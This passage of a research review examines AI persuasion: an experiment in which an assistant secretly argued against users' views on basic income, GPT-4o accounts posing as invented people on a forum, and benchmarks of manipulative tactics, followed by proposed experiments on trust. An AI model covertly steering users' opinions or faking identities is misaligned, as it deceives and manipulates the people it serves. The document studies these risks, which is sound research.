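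With the median answer, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter instead of $100. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, its cost per persuaded voter would rise from $74 to about $530. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since people who came through Meta engaged with it less than people on Prolific did.

Finding enough people to talk to the chatbot was also difficult. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement offering $1, only 73 (less than 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Prolific had about 110,000 active users in the United States, so persuading 5% of them would win just 5,500 votes.

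These prices are for a chatbot without an existing audience. A company with a popular assistant can reach its users without advertising, but most of their conversations with it are about recipes or work, so the company would still need an occasion to bring up politics.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez and colleagues tested how often such occasions arise. They emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled to use an assistant the researchers built. It could search the web, write code and hold spoken conversations. People who already used another AI could import a summary of their preferences. For four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do tasks such as planning a trip, to get them used to the assistant.

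They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for the next eight weeks. In the first, 1,422 people used an assistant with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income. It could do so at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only when the conversation already touched on something like jobs, taxes or automation. In the second, 1,106 people used the ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, but their final survey included one openly persuasive conversation about basic income with a separate chatbot. The researchers paid everyone $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any subject.

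Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm opinions about it and everyday conversations about money offer many chances to bring it up. Even so, eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by only 0.034 SD (95% confidence interval from just below zero to 0.069). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. On the proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the covert argument shifted about 1 percentage point of participants (interval from −1.6 to 3.7), compared with 21 points for the open conversation. No survey during the eight weeks detected an effect, and the estimates did not clearly grow over time.

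The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the first group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered it. The researchers then added an economics story to every participant's daily news summary and began suggesting financial topics on the home page. By the end of two months of regular paid use, 60% of the group had encountered basic income.

### Why the covert argument had so little effect

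The 0.034 SD is an intent-to-treat effect, so it includes people with whom the assistant never raised the subject. To estimate the effect on those it reached, Velez and colleagues divided by the share of people who heard the argument because of the secret instructions, a calculation known as a Wald ratio:

*effect on those reached = effect of assignment ÷ increase in share reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD*

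The share is 51% rather than 60% because it leaves out people whose assistant mentioned basic income but never argued for its assigned side. The calculation assumes that the instructions changed opinions only through those conversations. The 95% confidence interval for the result is 0.00 to 0.14 SD.

If rarity were the whole explanation, the people reached should have moved by about 0.36 SD, but they moved by a fifth of that. Limited reach halved the effect, and something else reduced it about fivefold. Velez and colleagues conclude that chatbots are highly persuasive once a persuasive conversation happens, but that such conversations are rare. This conclusion fits their results only if a passing remark doesn't count as a persuasive conversation.

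The remarks were short. Sentences naming basic income totalled a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. The remarks could also be half-hearted, as the assistant often conceded the benefits of basic income before expressing doubts about it. The covert effect was 0.057 SD among opponents of basic income, who were given arguments for it, and 0.022 SD among supporters, who were given arguments against it. The open conversation moved supporters more than opponents, so supporters were not simply harder to persuade.

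Hearing more of these remarks did not seem to make people more persuaded. The researchers used people's conversations from before the experiment to predict who would give the assistant the most opportunities to persuade them. The top third went on to have 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but the covert argument had no more effect on them.

Timing probably also contributed to the gap. Participants in the open conversation rated their opinions immediately afterwards, while those in the covert group might have last heard the argument weeks before the final survey. Among people who had given the assistant an opening in the 24 hours before that survey, the effect on those reached was about 0.14 SD. This was two-fifths of the open conversation's effect, from remarks about a quarter as long. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and people who talk about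 money the day before a survey may differ from other people.

The open conversation's effect would have faded too. If 40% of it remained after a month, as in the earlier experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, it would be about 0.14 SD, which is twice the covert effect on the people reached, down from five times. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks later that would have tested this, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

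### What the experiment implies about trust

When an assistant that people had used for one to three months tried to persuade them, the total effect was at most about 0.07 SD, including any advantage from familiarity. For restrained, covert persuasion on this issue, that makes it less worrying that one-shot tests leave out familiarity. But the result doesn't show how large the advantage was, because familiarity could have doubled the effect of each remark and still left the total very small.

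The experiment's closest measure of the role of trust was a comparison within the covert group. People who had trusted the assistant before the argument began moved by 0.060 SD, and the others by 0.021 SD. The effect was nearly three times as large among those who had trusted it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about −0.05 to 0.13 SD, which includes both no difference and the relational effect of 0.12 SD in the congestion-charge example. To detect a difference of 0.04 SD reliably, the researchers would have needed about ten times as many people.

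Even a significant difference would have been hard to interpret, because trust was not randomly assigned. People who trusted the assistant may have told it more about their finances, which would have given it more chances to make its argument. The larger effect on them would then be due to those extra chances rather than to a greater willingness to accept the argument.

Participants had the open conversation with the survey's chatbot, which was new to them, so it does not measure persuasion by a familiar assistant. No group heard the same open case from the assistant they had been using, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the persuader's familiarity from the effect of how it argued. In an earlier test on Prolific, open conversations about basic income with the assistant's two underlying models moved opinions by 0.56 and 0.82 SD. Those effects are larger than the 0.36 SD among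 the long-term participants, but they come from a different population, so they are weak evidence about whether using an assistant makes people warier of chatbots.

The familiar assistant did make a sustained argument once, in a pilot during the four weeks of habituation. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with it. It argued to half of them that social media is good for mental health and gave the rest a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 SD more than the balanced one. The gap shrank to 0.10 SD after three weeks and 0.03 SD after nine. So an assistant can change opinions once people are talking about the subject, but again no one had the same conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot.

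### What users noticed

Covert persuasion could damage the relationship it relies on. Compared with people who had the ordinary assistant, those in the covert group were 0.13 SD more likely to say it was trying to persuade them and 0.12 SD more likely to find it biased. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to recommend it and 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it. These differences are small, about 0.1 points on a five-point scale, but larger than the effect on opinions about basic income.

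Their trust in the assistant did not detectably fall, and neither did the number of messages they sent. The message count is less reassuring than it looks, because the researchers paid people to hold ten conversations a week, which gave anyone who wanted to leave a reason to wait until the study ended.

If a company argued more forcefully, users would be much more likely to notice. People rated the open chatbot 1.55 SD higher on trying to persuade them than others rated a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. Velez and colleagues argue that this limits what a company can achieve in secret, and that outside auditors could also look for slanted answers. But the trade-off depends on how easily users can leave. Most people in the experiment had used the assistant for only a few months, and many already had another one.

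### Is AI persuasion missing from the world?

In laboratory experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI is more persuasive than expert humans. Several writers have asked why so little of this persuasion seems to have appeared outside the laboratory. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still.

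*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the stronger claim that there is no evidence of AI persuasion working in elections or on social media. In the 2026 US midterm elections, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of this spending, but polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% replied. OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT covered five operations, none of which gained a real audience. Many operations have used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts.

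The election results are weak evidence. An AI-generated advertisement is a fixed message, and advertisements generally have very small effects, whoever makes them. Polls can be wrong by several points for many reasons, so they couldn't reveal whether AI had moved the result by one point. Velez and colleagues needed random assignment and more than 2,500 survey responses to detect their covert effect, and comparing polls with election results would not reveal an effect of that size.

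The 1.7% reply rate is more informative, because it measures reach directly. Tadepalli adds that 10–20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand people the campaign texted. Conversations in most experiments are much shorter, so a larger number of people probably had an exchange long enough to change their minds. Still, a chatbot that moved everyone who replied by 10 percentage points would shift the targeted voters by less than 0.2 points on average.

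Nearly all of Tadepalli's examples involve persuaders with no relationship to their audience, such as a campaign contacting people from an unfamiliar number or a social media account that nobody follows. He suggests that participants in experiments give the AI their attention and treat it as a trusted source by default, whereas people elsewhere do neither. If he is right, the failures of anonymous AI accounts reveal little about an assistant that people consult every day. They may even be a reason to study relationships more closely, since a relationship could provide the attention and trust that strangers don't get.

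Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, gives more weight to AI's apparent lack of real-world impact than to the experiments, and guesses that AI is more persuasive than a typical person but less persuasive than a typical professional. But he also describes a case in which AI seems to have done better outside the laboratory. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments written in the style of a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views, GPT-4o ranked around the 78th percentile of human writers. When researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum itself, the accounts reached about the 98th percentile.

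These percentiles are not directly comparable, because the contractors judged the quality of arguments while the forum's users reported whether their minds had changed. The Zurich accounts also invented identities, including a trauma counsellor and a victim of rape, which would be unethical in an ordinary experiment. People come to that forum to hear arguments, so the result is what Zaller's two steps would predict for an audience already willing to listen.

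### When rare conversations could still matter

People may come to discuss politics with chatbots more often. According to figures from Anthropic that Velez and colleagues cite, only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. But a small share of conversations can involve a much larger share of people. If everyone had 30 conversations a week and the political ones were spread evenly, 14% of people would have at least one. Political conversations are probably concentrated, though, among people who follow politics closely, whose views tend to be harder to change. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, reports that 13% of eligible UK voters used chatbots for election information in the week before the 2024 general election.

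Open conversations with a small share of users could also have as much total effect as covert persuasion of all users. If one user in twenty asked an assistant about the $1,500 proposal, and those conversations were as persuasive as the open one, which had a 21-point effect, the average shift across all users would be 0.05 × 21, or about 1 point. That would match the effect of eight weeks of covert argument with every user, at least until the effect of the open conversations faded.

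Velez and colleagues point out that small effects can also decide close elections. If half of all voters used an assistant that moved 1% of its users from one side of a referendum to the other, the gap between the sides would change by one point. However, Velez and colleagues' estimate of 1 point is compatible with no effect, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues or in prominent elections. The effect may be smaller than one point in general elections, where Kalla and Broockman estimated that campaign contact has no effect on which candidate people choose.

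How often persuasive conversations occur also depends partly on the persuader. In the covert experiment, participants had an average of about 18 conversations that gave the assistant an opening to discuss basic income, and it used only 11% of those openings. The assistant needed some restraint to avoid suspicion, but a bolder one could have raised the subject several times as often. The researchers also created more openings by changing the news summary and the home page, as any company that runs an assistant could.

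A friend has even more freedom to choose the moment. Someone who wants to persuade a friend to support the congestion charge can wait until they are both standing at a bus stop in heavy traffic, and can try again next week if that fails. An AI companion that could send the first message would have some of the same freedom. Its users might also put up with more persuasion before leaving, because leaving would mean losing a relationship and not just a tool, although none of these experiments tested that.

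## Experiments that would isolate the effect of trust

Velez and colleagues tested the openly persuasive conversation only with a chatbot that was new to participants. If half of the participants had heard the same case from the assistant they already knew, the difference would have shown how much familiarity adds to persuasion.

No published experiment seems to have isolated the effect of trust on persuasion by an AI. The main design below is therefore a proposal, although published studies have tried most of its parts.

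### The same case from a familiar or a new assistant

Participants would use one assistant for ordinary tasks for at least four weeks, with no attempt to persuade them. Researchers would then randomly assign each person to one of four conversations. Either the familiar assistant or one with a different name and appearance would argue for a policy or discuss a neutral topic, such as impressions of autumn, which Velez and colleagues used. Everyone would rate the policy just before and after the conversation.

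The quantity to estimate, which statisticians call the estimand, is the difference between the two persuasive effects:

*relational effect = (familiar persuasive − familiar neutral) − (new persuasive − new neutral)*

The average ratings of the congestion charge after the conversations might look like this:

| Assistant | Neutral chat | Persuasive chat | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 43 | 56 | 13 |
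| New | 42 | 52 | 10 |

The relational effect is 3 points. Comparing only the two persuasive chats would give 4, because in this example a chat with the familiar assistant raises ratings by 1 point even when nobody mentions the charge, perhaps by putting people in a better mood.

Because the random assignment comes after the weeks of use, people in all four groups would, on average, have the same experience of the assistant and like it equally. The drawback is that a month with one assistant may make people in the "new" groups more willing to trust any similar one, which would shrink the measured effect. Researchers could check this with an extra group, chosen at random when people enrol, that spends the month without the assistant.

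Researchers should randomize which side the assistant argues, so the experiment can also detect whether familiarity makes the assistant better at strengthening views people already hold.

A one-session version would make a cheap pilot. Everyone could have a short friendly chat with one agent, as some participants did in the experiment by Sasaki and Inaba, and then hear the argument from either that agent or another. Researchers could infer little about a month of use from a few minutes of acquaintance, but the pilot would expose faults in the procedure.

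### Keeping the model and the argument the same

Both assistants should use the same model and settings throughout the experiment. If the new assistant ran on a different model, the experiment would mostly compare models. In the tests that Velez and colleagues ran before their launch, the persuasive effects of their two models differed by 0.26 SD, more than twice the relational effect in the congestion-charge example.

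The AI's instructions matter as well. In the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, people whose AI had a memory were 0.35 SD less inclined to take its advice after the first session than people whose AI had none, even though the AI had nothing to remember at that point. The researchers think the cause may be that the memory version already had instructions for personalising its replies, which the other version lacked.

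Yazan and colleagues closely controlled their assistant's wording. The assistant used pre-written arguments and a template: a one-sentence answer, three bullet points and an invitation to reconsider the budget. Participants got a list of questions to ask, and the researchers set the model to vary its replies as little as possible. Even so, warm and tailored replies were easier to read than plain ones. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, the separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer statistically significant. The adjustment could not show whether readability caused those effects, because readability changed along with the assistant's manner.

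Strict scripts also prevent familiarity from changing the conversation. People might ask a familiar assistant more questions or tell it their real objections, and so hear more of its case. Researchers could randomly assign some people to read a fixed text from the assistant and others to talk with it freely. The fixed text would test whether people accept the same words more readily from a familiar source. The results of the free conversations would also reflect any effect of familiarity on what the person and the assistant say.

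### Adding memory as a separate factor

An assistant that someone has used for a month usually has a month of notes about them. To separate the notes from the acquaintance, an experiment needs all four combinations:

| | Uses notes about the person | Uses no notes |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar assistant | Ordinary long-term use | A known name and manner, but no personal references |
| New assistant | A stranger who has read the file | A complete stranger |

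Researchers could give a new assistant the familiar one's notes, so that participants talk to an unfamiliar assistant that has information about them. Velez and colleagues did something similar when they let participants import a summary from an AI they already used. It is harder to test a familiar assistant without notes, because one that suddenly forgot everything would seem broken. Researchers could let it keep its memory for everyday tasks but have it leave personal details out of the final conversation.

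Kirk and colleagues randomised memory over four weeks and found that it had little effect on attachment. Memory could still affect persuasion, because an assistant can use its notes about a user to choose arguments even if the notes don't increase the user's attachment.

### Randomising what builds trust

Velez and colleagues compared people who trust their assistant with people who don't. This comparison can't show that trust makes people easier to persuade. For example, some people may trust an assistant because it tends to share their opinions.

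In *When Do Sources Persuade?*, Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess (2022) faced the same problem with news outlets, which people may trust for their accuracy or for their politics. They invented an outlet called 24hr Nation and randomised its reputation. They told some of their 2,497 American participants that it had won a journalism award and met all of a watchdog's standards. They told others that it had won an "Ignoble Press Award" and severely violated those standards, and told the rest nothing about it. Participants later read either its editorials on policy or articles on unrelated subjects such as hiking.

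The bad reviews lowered trust by 0.55 points on a five-point scale, and about half of the reviews' effect on trust remained roughly six days later. The reviews affected persuasion less consistently. An editorial for trade protection moved people 0.18 points away from its position if they knew nothing about the outlet, but 0.38 points towards it if they had seen the good reviews, a difference of 0.56 points. An editorial for gun rights showed a similar pattern, but the result was significant in only one of two analyses. For a less partisan editorial, about subsidising wages when firms cut working hours, the reviews made no detectable difference.

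The bad reviews also seemed to make the case for trade protection more persuasive, which trust doesn't easily explain. Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess suggest that any review may have made the outlet more familiar. Their last wave had only about 180 people for each combination of reviews and editorials, enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 SD or more, unless people's earlier answers predicted their later ones well.

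People can learn that a source is reliable from a review or from their own experience with it. When the source is an assistant, researchers can randomise that experience as well.

| What to randomise | Published example | Proposed next step |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Clemm von Hohenberg and Guess: good reviews, bad reviews or none | Review an assistant instead of a news outlet |
| Accuracy | Jones and colleagues: right in all, half or none of four conversations | Weeks of practical questions, then a political argument |
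| Warmth | Kirk and colleagues: five levels over four weeks | End with the same argument, in the same tone, for everyone |
| Length of contact | Kirk and colleagues: one session or four weeks, in separate trials | Randomly assign people to either length in one trial |

The accuracy levels should be realistic, for example 80% and 95%, and people need to find out which answers were wrong. In experiments that vary the length of contact, the short-contact group should start later so that everyone hears the argument on the same day. Otherwise, a change in the news could look like an effect of the relationship.

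These experiments randomise the causes of trust, not trust itself, so an accurate assistant might become more persuasive for some other reason, such as making people doubt their own judgement. Economists sometimes deal with this problem by using a random event as an "instrument". Zenou and coauthors (2025) studied students at Sciences Po, a French university that assigned newcomers to short-term groups almost at random. They used shared group membership to estimate the effect of friendship, and found that friendship narrowed differences in political opinion by 40% of a standard deviation. The method assumes that sharing a group affects opinions only through friendship, although group members may also have had the same experiences in their first weeks.

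For an assistant, the matching assumption would be that accuracy makes it more persuasive only by raising trust, which is doubtful. But evaluators often don't need this assumption. If they want to know how persuasive an accurate assistant becomes after a month, they can measure the effect of accuracy on persuasion without knowing whether trust explains it.

### How many people the experiment needs

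The open conversation in the experiment by Velez and colleagues provides realistic figures for planning. Its effect was 0.36 SD with a standard error of 0.027, from about 510 people who had the persuasive chat and 896 who had the neutral one. From these numbers, one can work out the residual SD, which is how much people's final answers vary once the analysis has allowed for their earlier ones:

*residual SD = 0.027 ÷ √(1/510 + 1/896) ≈ 0.487*

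With four groups of equal size, the standard error of the relational effect is twice the residual SD divided by the square root of the group size. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 times its standard error. Rearranging gives:

*people per group = 4 × 2.8² × residual SD² ÷ effect²*

For an effect of 0.09 SD, this is 4 × 7.84 × 0.237 ÷ 0.0081, or about 920 people.

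| Relational effect (SD) | Share of the 0.36 SD effect | People per group | People in total | Payments to participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | One third | 520 | 2,080 | $54,000 |
| 0.09 | One quarter | 920 | 3,680 | $96,000 |
| 0.036 | One tenth | 5,740 | 22,960 | $600,000 |

The payments are based on the rates Velez and colleagues paid, $4 a week for four weeks and $10 for the final survey. They exclude staff and computing costs, and any payments to participants who drop out.

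About 30 people per group would be enough to detect the 0.36 SD effect of the open conversation itself. Detecting an effect a quarter of that size would take 16 times as many people per group, and comparing two effects instead of measuring one would double that number. This may be partly why nobody has run the experiment. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, planned their study to detect effects of 0.30 SD or larger.

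The last row of the table also shows how hard durability would be to measure. If a relational effect of 0.09 SD faded to 40% of its size within a month, it would be 0.036 SD, and detecting it would take over six times as many people.

The best way to save money is probably to shrink the neutral groups. If a chat about autumn has the same effect on people's views of a policy whichever assistant they talk to, comparing the two persuasive groups is enough to measure what familiarity adds. Detecting 0.09 SD would then take about 920 people in total instead of 3,680. A small neutral group would still be useful for estimating the persuasive effect without familiarity.

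Adding memory to the experiment requires few, if any, extra participants if the aim is only to estimate the average relational effect, because every participant still contributes to that average. Testing whether memory changes the relational effect takes four times as many people, or about 14,700 to detect a difference of 0.09 SD with full neutral groups.

### Real friends as a human baseline

To test whether a familiar assistant has as much influence as a friend, researchers need to include friends in the experiment, and one published method is to ask participants to bring one. In *Social relationship modulates advisor's brain response to advice-giving outcome evaluation*, researchers randomly assigned people to give advice in a card-guessing game either to a friend they brought or to a stranger. They excluded people in the friend group who couldn't bring a close friend of the same gender.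 Because this rule applied to only one group, the two groups may have differed in sociability.

A better version, also a proposal, would have every participant bring a friend. Suppose Maya brings Tom and Priya brings Sam. A coin toss decides whether Maya and Priya each try to persuade their own friend or the other's. On average, the friend and stranger groups would then have similar listeners and equally skilled persuaders. Other listeners, also chosen at random, would talk to an AI while their friend waited. If the listeners had already used an assistant for four weeks, half of this AI group could talk to that assistant and half to a new one.

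Friends tend to agree, and someone who suddenly argues for a view they have never held may seem insincere. Researchers could ask everyone about twenty policies in advance and choose one on which both persuaders disagree with both listeners. But friends who disagree may have already had the argument. The kind of friendship could matter too, since Zenou and coauthors found no significant influence between friends whose politics differed at the start.

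A human persuader's wording is harder to control than an AI's. In *Feedback and Direction Sources Influence Navigation Decision Making on Experienced Routes*, volunteers recorded spoken directions for a route and then invited close friends to take part. Persuaders could record a fixed script, which researchers would play to either the persuader's friend or a stranger. A friend reading a script can sound odd, so some pairs should also talk freely.

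People may also go along with a friend just to please them. In *An Experimental Study on the Influence of Friends and Popular Peers*, 457 participants aged 11 to 18 played a card game after seeing the choices of a friend or a popular classmate. Some chose in private, and others knew that their peers would see their choices. If a persuasion experiment made the same comparison and found that friends had more influence than others only when they would see the answers, this would suggest politeness rather than a change of mind.

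The experiment to measure the friend baseline could be fairly small. An ordinary friend would need a relational effect of 8.2 percentage points to match the AI in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. If the residual SD is 15 points on the 0–100 scale, detecting an effect that large would take about 50 listeners paired with a friend and 50 with a stranger. Detecting a 3-point effect would take about 390 in each group.

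### What to measure

Having participants rate the policy before and after the conversation makes the result comparable with one-shot evaluations, but it may miss how trust affects behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether 14,779 UK adults would sign real petitions. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. In two experiments, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points.

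Across versions of the AI, changes in attitudes were only weakly correlated with signatures gained (0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second). With so few versions, the true correlation could still be moderate. Even so, researchers should not assume that a relational effect on opinions will carry over to actions. The AI changed attitudes mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but increased signing mainly among those who did. A trusted assistant might therefore get supporters to act without changing anyone's mind.

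The petition experiments also measured donations and effort on a dull task, in which people could click a screen up to 100 times to raise money. This task would be useful for studying relationships, because people might work harder for an assistant they like even if they find its arguments no more convincing.

To measure how long the effect lasts, researchers would ask for the same ratings again after one month and after several months. In the meantime, either all participants or none should keep using the original assistant. If only the familiar group kept using it, continued contact could preserve the effect in that group alone.

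Trust may also make people resist persuasion less. Researchers can count how often participants object, ask for evidence, look something up or change the subject, as long as the procedure leaves them free to do so. Participants in the Talk2AI study were not fully free, because Carrillo and colleagues gave them cards suggesting ways to challenge the AI, required ten turns, and told the model never to let anyone change the subject. These rules kept the debates going but would hide any drop in resistance as people grew used to the AI. In the proposed experiment, participants could end the conversation whenever they liked without losing pay. The people scoring the transcripts should not know which assistant was speaking.

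The last outcome to measure is how much people trust the assistant after learning that it was trying to persuade them. Researchers have to tell participants this eventually, so asking about trust again takes little extra work. They could also offer another free month with the assistant and record who accepts, since what people do may differ from what they say. A company that used its assistant this way would risk losing its users if trust collapsed, but could do it repeatedly if trust survived.

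Disclosure might also undo the persuasion, which would spoil the later measurements. Researchers could tell a random half of participants immediately and the rest after the one-month survey, if an ethics board allowed the delay. Comparing the halves would show whether disclosure undoes the persuasion, and whether it does so less when the persuader was a familiar assistant.

### When people drop out

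If people who dislike the assistant drop out, the effect on the results depends on when the random assignment takes place.

In the main design, random assignment comes after the weeks of use, so people who leave during those weeks can't make the groups unequal. Velez and colleagues did this, and about 81% of each group answered the final survey, with differences between groups of under half a percentage point. However, the result applies only to the kind of person who stays, and only 71% of the people who enrolled in their study reached the random assignment. Those who left might have become harder to persuade as they got to know the assistant, and the experiment would not detect this.

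An experiment that randomises warmth, accuracy or length of contact has to assign people at the start, and different kinds of people may then drop out of each group. Suppose 90% of people with a warm assistant finish but only 80% of those with a cold one. The warm group's finishers then include some people who would have left if their assistant had been cold. To estimate how much this could matter, researchers can remove a ninth of the warm group's finishers, which leaves the same share of each group. They do this twice, once removing the most persuaded people and once the least persuaded. With a residual SD of 0.487 and normally distributed answers, this changes the warm group's average by about 0.10 SD in either direction, which is more than the 0.09 SD effect the experiment was meant to detect.

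To remedy this, researchers should keep following people who stop using the assistant. They should invite everyone to the final conversation and pay them for taking part, regardless of how much they have used the assistant. They should then estimate the intent-to-treat effect, which accounts for the chance that someone stops using it.

High completion rates are possible over a few weeks. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, 89% of participants completed all four weeks. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, just under 10% dropped out over five days, with no detectable difference in dropout between groups. But generous pay also keeps people talking to an assistant they would otherwise have abandoned. To see how much this affects the result, researchers could randomly vary the pay, or pay only for surveys after the first two weeks.

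## Testing in groups, with simulated users and on deployed systems

Even a well-run comparison of familiar and new assistants misses what participants pass on to each other, because it tests them individually. It also takes months, and because researchers pay people to use the assistant, it can't show how often they would encounter persuasion without payment. To address these limits, researchers can enrol whole groups, simulate the users, or study assistants that people already use.

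### Randomising whole groups

Suppose a random half of the staff in an office discuss the congestion charge with a chatbot, which shifts their views by 10 points. They repeat its arguments over lunch, and their colleagues' views shift by 2 points. A researcher who compares the two halves will find an effect of 8 points and conclude that the average shift across the office was 4 points, when it was actually 6.

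Trust can spread in the same way. If an experiment gives some people an accurate assistant and others an unreliable one, colleagues who discuss their assistants may all become warier of them.

The solution is to randomise offices instead of people. Nobody in the comparison offices talks to the chatbot, so the difference between the treated and comparison offices includes the spillover. If only half the staff in the treated offices talk to the chatbot, researchers can also measure the spillover separately by comparing the other half with staff in the comparison offices.

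This costs precision, because people who work together tend to hold similar views and hear the same news. Twenty colleagues therefore provide less information than twenty people with no connection to each other. The design effect is the number of times more people an experiment needs as a result:

*design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ*

Here *m* is the number of people in each group. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, is 0 if members of a group are no more alike than strangers, and 1 if they all give the same answer.

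The covert experiment by Velez and colleagues, with 2,566 people, found an effect of 0.034 SD with a standard error of 0.018. Suppose they had randomised whole offices of 20 people, with an intraclass correlation (ρ) of 0.05. The design effect would be 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, and the standard error would grow by its square root, to 0.025. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.015 to 0.083 SD, so the effect would no longer be close to significance. Regaining the lost precision would take about 5,000 people in 250 offices.

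| People per group | Design effect if ρ = 0.01 | If ρ = 0.05 | If ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.04 | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 20 | 1.19 | 1.95 | 2.90 |
| 100 | 1.99 | 5.95 | 10.90 |

Adding people to the same groups soon stops helping. With a ρ of 0.05, 50 offices cannot provide more information than 1,000 unconnected people (50 ÷ 0.05), however many staff they have. Adjusting for people's earlier answers usually helps more, because those answers reflect much of what colleagues have in common.

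A group experiment on trust could give each team a shared assistant for a month. Either that assistant or a new one would then argue for a policy in the team's chat. But most people also have friends outside their team, and some of the effect would spread through them. Effects spread less from schools and remote villages than from offices, which may be one reason researchers have run so many group experiments there.

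### Language models in place of people

A language model can simulate the person being persuaded. Simulated conversations are cheap and harm nobody, and thousands can run overnight. They would be ideal for studying long relationships if simulated users reacted as people do.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) used a system called PersuasionTrace to test how closely simulated users match real people in single conversations. The researchers first had GPT-5 argue with people recruited online, who rated their belief after every message. About half barely changed their belief. The rest shifted a lot early on, then went part of the way back.

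The researchers then built a simulated user whose beliefs form a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities. For example, the user's belief that social media are making people stupid might depend partly on its belief that short videos reduce attention spans. When the persuader sends a message, a language model splits it into separate claims. The network raises or lowers the probabilities that those claims bear on, and the language model writes a reply that reflects the updated probabilities.

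GPT-5.4 scored 50 conversations of each kind from 0 to 100 on how human the user being persuaded seemed. The Bayesian user averaged 81 and real people averaged 80, while two versions of an ordinary language model playing the user averaged about 64.

These scores show that the Bayesian user's conversations looked human to another AI, but not that it can predict what people will believe. The researchers tested prediction by giving each simulated user one person's starting beliefs and comparing its final beliefs with those of a similar person. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was almost the same for the Bayesian user (0.143) and the ordinary ones (0.145), and the test covered only one topic.

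The ordinary simulated users had a more obvious fault. One of the six persuaders in the study only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. It ranked first or second with the ordinary users, ahead of at least four leading models, but last with the Bayesian user. A laboratory that ranked its models with a poor simulator could therefore get the order badly wrong.

Language models respond to something like a relationship. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) had two copies of the same model chat for three turns to build rapport. One then challenged the other's answer to a contested question. The challenge was always worded the same way, so only the relationship varied, as it should in an experiment with people. Rapport made the models significantly more likely to change their answers, and so did instructions describing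 a long collaboration.

The control models had no earlier conversation, so some of the effect may come from having any conversation first. The models were also far easier to persuade than people are. Even without rapport, the challenge changed between 36% and 78% of answers to one set of questions, depending on the model. The trust that models expressed in a questionnaire had either little correlation with how easily they changed their answers or a strong negative one. If the same were true of people, surveys of trust would be a poor substitute for measuring persuasion.

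Benchmarks with longer conversations have similar limits. In *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026), ten models tried to persuade simulated clients with detailed personalities, usually over three rounds and at most six. Showing the persuader the client's profile raised its score by 18% on average. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with real people, personalisation increased the effect by only about 4 or 5%. The scales differ, but a model acting out a written profile may be unusually receptive to arguments that refer to that profile. Han and colleagues compared their simulated clients with humans in only 50 conversations by five people, and found moderate correlations of 0.45 to 0.50.

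*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 four-turn scenarios for 15 manipulative tactics, including encouraging users to become dependent. GPT-4o played the user and judged the conversations. This method can show which models encourage dependence on themselves, which would be useful to know before a release, but it can't show whether people would become dependent.

### Why simulations can't yet stand in for months of trust

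None of these conversations lasted more than a few turns. Researchers could tell a simulated user that it has known an assistant for a year, but it would then act out such a relationship based on its training data, without having spent a year finding out which of the assistant's answers were wrong.

Errors may also build up over a long simulation. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared six models with 391 people in the UK who read Reddit comments on three topics. When the models started from a person's real opinion, five of the six showed no systematic bias. When they made up the starting opinion, all six failed to reproduce how people changed their minds. In a simulation of several months, every conversation after the first starts from an opinion that the simulation produced.

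The same problem affects simulated groups. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tracks how one agent's influence spreads or fades among others. Such simulations are an easy way to explore ideas about spillover, but models generate the agents' opinions, and influence could spread quite differently among people.

The most basic obstacle is that nobody has measured how much a month of use adds to an assistant's persuasiveness, so there are no human results to check a simulation against. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user leaves out trust built through a relationship. A convincing test would be to use a simulator to predict the result of a long human experiment before running it.

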